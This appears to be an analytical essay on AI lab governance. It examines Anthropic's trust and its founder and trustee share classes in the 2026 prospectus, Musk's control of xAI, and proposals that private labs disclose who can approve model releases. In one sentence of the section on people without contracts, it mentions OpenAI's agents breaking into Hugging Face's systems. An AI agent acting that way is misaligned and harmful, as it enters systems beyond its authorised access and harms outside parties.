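The board vote was probably the harder one to win. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so two opponents could stop an amendment. Two directors were therefore enough to protect the trust, and it had the right to elect two from July 2024. Stein-Perlman had expected it to be well protected once it elected three. On the later board of seven, 75% means six directors, so the trust's four could block an amendment even if two of them changed sides. Stockholders couldn't easily replace those directors to get around this, because only the trust could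 remove them without cause.

By 2026 the press was describing the rules for removing the trust as an 85% threshold. This left out the group-by-group route, which might have been easier, and the board vote, which was probably harder.

The trust agreement remained unpublished, and Stein-Perlman thought it probably gave stockholders most of their power over the trust. If the failsafe was in that document, stockholders might be able to use it without amending the charter. He was less sure about the enforcement clause. An independent person later told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's rules, though he had not verified this.

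He also couldn't explain why the trust had been slow to use its power. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the election of Jay Kreps, a technology executive, until May 2024.

### What outsiders believed before the prospectus

In mid-2026, analysts at the financial data company PitchBook still did not know whether a dual-class structure would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control of Anthropic, or whether the trust would keep its status. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) listed both as "binary unknowns". PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard.

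The first firm news about the founders came on August 18, when *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that they would receive stock with extra votes, citing two people familiar with the plans. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, and his six co-founders had roughly equal stakes, so ordinary shares would have left them with little voting power after a listing. The reporters could not learn the specifics and noted that the plans might change.

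The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* repeated the story and noted that Bloomberg had also reported it. It added some details missing from the original, saying that the new shares would carry more votes each and that the founders would in practice keep "the final word on company strategy and leadership".

Weinberg and Pau also reported that the trustees earned hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, received no shares, often attended board meetings and gave advice on policy and safety. According to press reports, the trustees also had a part in the limited rollout of Anthropic's Mythos model. These accounts are modest evidence of practical authority, since people who hear the board's discussions are better informed than people who only vote on its membership. They don't show that the trustees could have stopped the rollout.

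In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to give the founders collective control over most corporate matters. Reuters then obtained the confidential filing. Its story, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, described a single share with 50.1% of the vote on key matters, which the seven founders would direct by majority. It also reported that the founders' share and the ordinary shares would fill three board seats and the trust would fill four.

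In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong on October 7, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported that nothing in the charter let stockholders override the trust, and that the trust's stock could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman had read an earlier version of the charter similarly but had distrusted that reading because it seemed "crazy". loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, and that an unpublished voting agreement might limit whom the trust could appoint. The writer also predicted that Anthropic would amend the charter again just before the listing.

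According to the post, Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. For at least five months, the board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, even though the trust had the right to a majority. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he could have decided whether to release a model if the three trust directors had wanted to hold it back and the other three had wanted to release it.

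Four days before Anthropic filed, the Swiss magazine Bilanz published a Wall Street Journal article in German, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). It described an opaque trust that picks four of seven directors and can stop company decisions. The claim that the trust can stop decisions is too broad if it means that trustees have a general veto. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the trust's advance approval in only one situation, and otherwise the trust has to work through the directors it elects.

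### What the prospectus added

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26. On November 18 it priced the offering of 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, and it expected the offering to close two days later (Anthropic 2026). Now that the shares trade, the structure described in the prospectus is in effect.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. Three of them carry no economic rights.

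| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Stockholder matters generally, with one vote a share |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders, the Founder LLC, which has the only share | The same matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
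| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Unlike ordinary supervoting stock, the Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the vote, whatever the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, put each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares and reported that Anthropic had placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in a fund for public benefit. The 5% figure implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%.

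If the founders' shares had ten votes each and everyone else's had one, the founders would start with 53% of the vote and fall to 17% after giving away 80% of their stock, as each has pledged to do. The Class F share keeps them at 50.1% throughout. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so four people who together own about 1% of the company could eventually outvote all the other stockholders on most matters.

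If the founders can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, explained that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms after that, which slows any attempt to replace the board.

The prospectus also settled who counts as a founder. Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021 and co-leads its Labs team, is not in the Founder LLC. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found this in a footnote on page 248. Earlier public evidence conflicted. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at an event in 2024, but Anthropic called Mann a co-founder on October 14, 2026, less than two weeks before it filed. An outsider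 who listed the founders from the company's announcements could easily have assumed that Mann would share control.

The old charter had a similar problem. Its group-by-group threshold applied to the "Founders", but it left the definition of that term to the unpublished voting agreement. Even with a full list of stockholders, an outsider could not have been certain whose shares to count.

The public knows who directs the Class F share today but still doesn't know who might direct it next. Dina noted that the seven founders can name ranked successors confidentially.

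### How the earlier claims held up

A claim that doesn't match the prospectus may have been accurate when it was made. Anthropic, for example, created the Class F share for the listing, after Stein-Perlman and loops had read the charter. The table marks such claims as "overtaken" and uses "wrong" only for claims whose mismatch the company's later changes can't explain.

| Claim | Basis | Score | What the later evidence shows |
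|---|---|---|---|
| The trust will elect most of the board (Anthropic, 2023) | The company's own account | Right | It elects four of seven directors, with a condition on one |
| Stockholders can overrule or abolish the trust (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*) | The company's vague wording | Unresolved | The charter had no easy route, but the trust agreement may |
| A change to the trust needs 85% of votes or three separate groups, plus 75% of directors (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*) | The charter | Overtaken | The listing replaced the share classes that the rule relied on |
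| Google and Amazon can't vote for directors | Court filings and Amazon's accounts | Right | Both hold non-voting Class N stock |
| Founder control is a yes-or-no question (PitchBook) | Analysts' judgment | Wrong | The founders control most stockholder votes but not most board seats |
| The founders will get extra votes (Weinberg and Pau) | Two unnamed people | Right | The Class F share has 50.1% |
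| The founders' shares will carry more votes each (The Next Web) | A retelling | Wrong | One share carries a fixed percentage |
| The founders get 50.1%, and the trust elects four directors of seven (The Jerusalem Post) | A leaked copy of the filing | Right | The public version matches |
| Nobody else can override the trust under the charter (loops) | The charter | Overtaken | Employees may now decide on one of its directors |
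| Trustees took part in the Mythos rollout | Press reports | Unresolved | Voting rights can't confirm it |

No claim that came directly from a document was wrong at the time, though two are now out of date. Weinberg and Pau relied on people rather than documents, and were right partly because they claimed no more than their sources knew. The Next Web was wrong because it added a detail that the original reporters had said they couldn't learn. Its guess was reasonable, since founders' shares usually carry more votes each.

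Ten claims about one company are too few to show how reliable each kind of evidence is in general. Anthropic had also explained far more about its structure than most private labs do, so outsiders started with more information than they would have about Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence.

### Whether the trust can check the founders

Outsiders still disagreed about the trust's power after Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The Reuters report carried by KSL, based on the same filing, ranked the founders' company second to the trust in board elections.

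The case for the trust starts with its four directors, who can outvote the other three on anything the board decides by majority, including whether to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to change this, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors. They also can't weaken the trust by issuing more stock, and the trust's share has no expiry date.

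The case against depends largely on one of the four seats. According to TechCrunch's account, relayed in Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), this seat belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates this director or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. The trust is therefore guaranteed only three of the seven seats. The only sign of this on the prospectus's cover page is the statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

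Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq would normally require that committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic. The co-founders have no Class E stock, so they can't vote alongside the employees. They may not need to, because Anthropic's employees might be as loyal to the people who hired them as OpenAI's were to Sam Altman in 2023.

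How much this weakens the trust depends on timing. If the trust's four directors already agree that the company should hold back a model, they can outvote the other three immediately, without involving the employees. But if the designated director sides with the founders, the trust would have to replace that director to get its majority, and the committee could refer the replacement to the employees. The trust is therefore stronger if it chooses independent-minded directors well before a dispute begins than if it tries to change the board during one.

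The trust's record gives the skeptics some support. It didn't elect its first director until May 2024, and it still had an empty board seat in late October 2026. By August it was down to three trustees, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move makes the trustees' independence harder to take for granted, though one case doesn't show that trustees go easy on the company in the hope of a job. But the trust had no public dispute to win in those months, and choosing a director for one of the world's most valuable companies might well take time.

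Anthropic has since added a fourth trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole arrangement.

Even if the trust could overrule the founders, its trustees might not want to. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The other trustees are a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a national security expert. They may be excellent at choosing directors, but they probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the founders are much more likely than the trustees to know what a decision is worth, and so to settle it in practice.

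The trust seems able to check the founders in a slow disagreement about how to run the company, but it is doubtful that it could do so in a sudden fight over a release. Outsiders can't be much more certain until the trust and the founders openly disagree.

### SpaceX's prospectus and control of xAI

Before SpaceX published its prospectus, outsiders had good reason to think that Elon Musk controlled xAI. The lab's Nevada record was among the evidence, but little of it showed how much control he had.

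According to SpaceX's filing, Musk has 85% of the votes in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, so the belief that he controls xAI was right for the period after the listing. If he owned all the ten-vote Class B stock and no other shares, he would need about 36% of SpaceX's shares to cast that many votes.

SpaceX's filing can't confirm that Musk controlled xAI in earlier years. Weinberg and Pau noted that SpaceX adopted its two classes of stock ahead of the June offering, much as Anthropic created its Class F share ahead of its own offering. xAI's earlier stockholders might also have held vetoes or board seats that ended when SpaceX bought the company. Musk very probably did control xAI in those years, but the evidence is still the thinner record from before the filing.

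The two prospectuses also describe different kinds of founder control. Musk can decide a SpaceX stockholder vote alone, whereas Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to direct Anthropic's Class F share, and the trust still elects most of the board. But Musk's votes come from stock he owns, so he would lose his majority if he sold or gave away enough of it, while Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their stock and keep theirs. Outsiders can therefore tell whether either arrangement is weakening by watching Musk's shareholdings at SpaceX and the membership of the Founder LLC at Anthropic.

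## Should private labs have to disclose who holds authority?

Anthropic's prospectus settled questions that outsiders had argued about for three years, but the company published it only because it wanted to sell shares to the public. A lab that can raise enough money privately may never publish one. Some legal scholars think large private companies should have to disclose more whether or not they list, and a few writers now apply this argument to AI developers.

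The case for making labs disclose who holds authority rests on four claims: labs make decisions that affect people who have no contract with them, the existing record leaves it unclear who makes those decisions, a compulsory filing would show who holds authority in practice and not only who holds it legally, and the benefits would outweigh the burden. A person could accept the first two claims and still doubt that another filing would help.

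### People with no contract

Customers, employees and investors can question a lab before choosing to deal with it, but Hugging Face had no such chance before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Moini argues in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* that the leading labs are becoming infrastructure, because other companies build their models into operating systems, browsers and health records. A patient whose hospital uses one of these records systems has no agreement with the lab that made the model.

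Fan (2016), in *Regulating Unicorns*, made a similar argument about unicorns, private companies worth $1 billion or more. Uber and Airbnb were changing transport and lodging in cities around the world, and the public knew little about either except what they told the press. Fan proposed extra disclosure for any private company that reached that valuation. Much of her case concerns employees and small stockholders, though. When BlackBerry bought the software company Good Technology in 2015, the common stock that many employees held was worth 44 cents a share, about a seventh as much as the investors' preferred stock.

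One objection is that the people involved can protect their own interests. In *Time Enough for Counting*, Cable tracked the 32 startups that qualified as unicorns when the term first appeared. He suggested, as a preliminary hypothesis, that bargaining among founders, employees and investors works well enough to make ambitious reform unnecessary. Investors can bargain for information. Fan describes the venture industry's model agreement, under which major investors receive regular financial statements, budgets and business plans. Some also negotiate the right to send an observer to board meetings. If investors use what they learn to restrain reckless managers, people outside the company benefit too.

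According to Lipton (2019), in *Not Everything is About Investors*, American reformers proposed that corporations disclose information to the general public in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s. Both times, the result was disclosure for investors, on the theory that they would stand in for everyone else. Lipton argues that this compromise has failed because large investors use their better information to push managers to serve investors' interests at the expense of consumers and employees.

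Venture investors may not even protect themselves. Pollman (2019), in *Startup Governance*, explains that a startup's directors need its valuation to keep rising so that it can raise the next round, which gives them a reason to put growth ahead of compliance. Investors also compete to invest in the best companies, which discourages them from confronting founders. Bill Gurley, whose firm Benchmark had a seat on Uber's board, said of investors known for doing so that "if you get a reputation like that you won't win the next deal". Pollman claims only that investors have these reasons to go easy on founders, not that they routinely fail as monitors. Jones (2017), in *The Unicorn Governance Trap*, is harsher and blames then-recent scandals on investors' blind faith in founders.

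Even investors have complained about how little highly valued private companies disclose. In 2015 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it "scary". Ten years later his firm led the funding round in which Mira Murati asked for a board vote that outweighed everyone else's.

A better objection to required disclosure is that plenty of businesses can hurt strangers, but AI labs have more freedom to set their own rules than, for example, chemical plants. Governments mostly regulate what chemical plants do, through detailed safety rules and inspectors, and few people living near one care which manager approves a new process. AI labs still write most of their own rules for release and can amend them. When the law leaves a decision to a company, it matters more who in the company makes it. The argument for disclosure is strong for labs with the most capable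 models and much weaker for a lab that has yet to build anything dangerous.

### How much outsiders can already find out

Outsiders can sometimes learn who holds authority without new disclosure rules. Fan paid $82 for a rushed copy of Airbnb's charter and learned that its seed investors elected one director, its Series B investors another and its common stockholders three. Later evidence has revealed no mistakes by people who read Anthropic's charter carefully. OpenAI's public agreement with California's attorney general gives more detail about who appoints its directors than many listed companies would.

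Outsiders know much less about who makes decisions about models. xAI's safety framework doesn't name anyone who can approve a release, and it is still unclear who at OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Information also tends to come out late. Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions became public more than six years after a memo described them. As Pollman notes, the public usually learns about oversight failures at startups through leaks or legal action, so nobody knows how common these failures are.

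Even information on file can fail to reach the people who need it. In slides for a law class, Gadinis (2026) says xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year, but state filings suggest it was one for less than half that time. The error is small, but Gadinis teaches the subject and made it two years after xAI gave up the status.

The gap in public knowledge is narrower than some advocates suggest. Outsiders can often work out who elects a lab's directors, but they seldom know who can release a model or who could stop that person.

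### Whether a filing would reveal real authority

Platt (2023) argues in *Unicorniphobia* that the scholars calling for tighter rules on private companies rely heavily on the example of Theranos without showing that their reforms would have stopped its fraud. Theranos sold blood tests that didn't work. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, lied to doctors, patients, regulators, investors and her own board, and Platt sees no reason to think she would have been more truthful in securities filings.

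The Theranos case suggests that even an accurate statement of formal authority can do harm. The company's board included former cabinet secretaries and a general, and one investor testified that he invested because he trusted them to run the company. He knew who the directors were, but they were not in charge. An AI lab could similarly reassure outsiders by naming a distinguished safety committee with the power to stop a release, even if nobody told the committee about releases in time to stop them.

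However, few labs are likely to be frauds on the scale of Theranos. The mistakes about xAI's legal form came from people who had not checked, and the uncertainty about GPT-6.1 comes from an announcement that didn't say who decided. A required filing would do little to stop determined liars, but it would reduce vagueness, because an executive who has to name the decision-maker can't just write that the company will proceed if risks "are determined to be acceptable".

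Labs could also move control into agreements that the filing doesn't cover. Jill Fisch complained in *Stealth Governance* that startups already use private contracts for rules that belong in the charter. If a lab had to report only what its charter contained, an investor who wanted an undisclosed veto would ask for it in a contract. The filing would therefore have to cover every agreement that lets someone block a release or protects the person who approves it. Legislators could go further and refuse to let anyone enforce a veto that the lab left out of its filing, much as Delaware already requires companies to put a director's extra votes in the charter. But courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, so California or New York would struggle to impose that penalty on a Delaware lab. Delaware or Congress could do it more easily.

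A rule requiring labs to disclose who holds authority would not capture informal influence. Satya Nadella advised Sam Altman about possible directors without relying on any right that Microsoft could have listed. At best, outsiders could learn from a filing who should win if a disagreement became a legal dispute. This is still useful because people bargain with their legal rights in mind, as OpenAI's old directors did before they gave up their seats in 2023.

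### Rivals, targets and other costs

Platt quotes the law professor Geoffrey Manne's warning that forced disclosure discourages companies from gathering information "that is valuable when kept secret". Platt's main example is Moderna, which stayed private from 2010 until late 2018. For much of that time it was secretive and overhyped, with no product on the market and hardly any peer-reviewed papers. Platt thinks that stricter rules in those years might well have delayed its COVID-19 vaccine. He concedes that this is speculation, but says the same of predictions about the benefits of reform. He also cites studies finding that companies tend to innovate less after they go public.

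These are serious arguments against making private labs report like listed ones, but they are much weaker against requiring a short statement of who can approve a release. Moderna's secrecy protected its science and plans, whereas knowing which executive approves a model wouldn't enable a rival to copy it. A competitor might learn whom to recruit, or that investors could outvote a founder, but those are small advantages.

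Naming people is riskier, because whoever can approve the release of a powerful model is worth threatening, bribing or hacking. Platt adds that the public often chooses whom to pressure without any factual basis, and that companies may respond with too many precautions. Some advocates of disclosure would welcome more precautions at AI labs, but that wouldn't justify the harassment of a safety officer. Most chief executives and directors are already well known, but for more junior staff, a lab could publish the office and give the person's name only to a regulator. Similarly, under New York's new law, the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed but not the people they name as contacts.

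On the other side, Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, argues that regulators can't prohibit practices they don't know about and employees can't leave for better companies they can't identify. She would require all large American companies to report on their governance, among other subjects, for the benefit of people who aren't investors. If AI labs had to do this, a safety researcher with two job offers could find out which lab lets someone other than the chief executive block a launch, and officials could know whom to question first after an accident.

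Platt reasonably demands that reformers name a harm their rule would have prevented, and it is hard to point to a dangerous release that a filing would have stopped. The case for disclosure therefore depends on requiring little work from labs. A narrow statement about who decides on releases is probably acceptable, since a lab that knows the answer can write it in an afternoon. The requirement would also reveal when a lab doesn't know, which is a problem worth finding. The case for imposing all of a listed company's duties on private labs is much weaker.

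### Public filing, confidential filing or audit

Fan's proposal builds on documents that companies already produce. Companies would have 90 days after a funding round that valued them at $1 billion or more to describe their boards, voting arrangements and investors' vetoes in plain language on Form D, and to post their charters online. Fan expects some companies to avoid Form D by using a different exemption, and would require them to post the same information on their websites.

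The SEC has considered something similar. Platt recounts that its plan to push unicorns into going public failed, and that in January 2023 one commissioner proposed requiring large private companies to make regular disclosures as a condition of using Regulation D. For AI, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing section on AI governance and risk in companies' annual reports. It also proposes reversing Congress's 2012 changes to the rules on when a private company must register. Before then, 500 stockholders of any kind were enough, which is why Google had to register in 2004. Restoring that limit could cover a lab with many employee stockholders but miss one with a few rich backers. The proposal is also based on what matters to investors, so a lab might still not disclose who can halt a launch.

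Anyone who knows better, such as a former employee, can point out a mistake in a public filing. Only officials can do that with a confidential filing, but the lab can safely give them names and contracts.

New York's disclosure rule shows how easily officials could collect the wrong facts. From January 2027, the section reproduced in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large private developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. If Anthropic had filed one before it went public, it would have had to list Google, which held 14% but couldn't vote for directors. It would not have had to list Dario Amodei, who held about 2%, or, probably, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power doesn't come from an economic stake. The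 penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a lab that raises billions.

The rules for British banks are a better model. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a map of their senior managers' responsibilities, with a statement of what each manager is responsible for. The public can look up who holds the senior posts but can't see the map. A similar map for AI labs could show who is responsible for releases and large training runs. Its value would depend on whether officials understood it and acted on it, and outsiders would have trouble judging that. California already receives reports every three months on labs' internal use of their models, according to METR (2026), and the public can't tell what the state does with them.

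An audit is the only one of these designs that could test practical authority. An auditor could take a lab's last ten releases and check who signed each one, who objected and whether the objections made any difference. But the lab would normally choose and pay the auditor, and Platt points out that Theranos could have deceived outside auditors or drawn them into the fraud, as it did with others who vouched for it. The auditor also needs a written procedure to compare with what happened, and xAI's published framework would provide almost nothing to check. According to the National Law Review, California requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but evaluators who test a model don't necessarily ask who approved it.

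If legislators adopt only one design, the best choice is probably a short public filing, with junior staff named only to a regulator. It costs little and gives later auditors a record to check. It may also be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

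### One page from three labs

Suppose each lab had to file a single page naming who can approve a release, who can overrule that person and who can remove them. The page would have to include rights that come from private contracts, and the lab would have to update it when an answer changed. The answers below are reconstructions from the evidence about each lab, and some are guesses.

| Lab and date | Can approve a release | Can overrule that person | Can remove that person |
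|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, late 2025 | Probably Murati | Nobody on the board, if the leaked terms took effect | Holders of most of the stockholder votes, probably the founding team |
| xAI, 2024 | Musk, or someone he had chosen | Probably Musk | Probably Musk |
| OpenAI, early November 2023 | Altman, or staff acting for him | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board |

Thinking Machines Lab's page would have been the most valuable, because it would have shown whether the voting terms that leaked in the spring survived the negotiations. On Fan's timetable, the page would have been due by about autumn 2025. If the duty to file had depended on revenue, as California's main duties do, the lab would probably have been exempt.

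Even with the page, outsiders wouldn't have known whether "the founding team" meant Murati alone or a group able to dismiss her. They also couldn't have learned from it that Barret Zoph and two colleagues were about to leave for OpenAI, and those departures may have mattered more to the lab than any vote.

For xAI, the page would have named an approver, which the company's framework still didn't do in 2026. It would also have shown any investor veto over releases and documented Musk's control in the years before SpaceX bought the company, for which there is little evidence of it. But it would not have shown that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation, so it would not have kept Musk's lawyer from getting that wrong in court. Even if all three boxes had named Musk, readers couldn't have told how many releases he left to his staff while he ran his other companies.

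OpenAI's page would have been accurate but a poor guide to what happened after the board dismissed Altman. It would have shown that a majority of the board could dismiss him and that no investor could legally prevent it, so a reader on November 17, 2023, would have expected the dismissal to last. The page would not have covered the pressure from staff and investors that reversed the dismissal. It would probably also have omitted Altman's informal pact with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, because the board didn't know about it.

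The page would also not have shown a weakness in the board's power over releases. The directors could overrule Altman, but not on a launch they didn't know about, and two of them said they weren't told about ChatGPT's in advance. A fourth line, listing who must be told about a release and how many days beforehand, would have shown this weakness. If OpenAI had filed a page with that line before releasing ChatGPT, it would have had to commit to giving the directors notice or publicly disclose that it had no obligation to do so.
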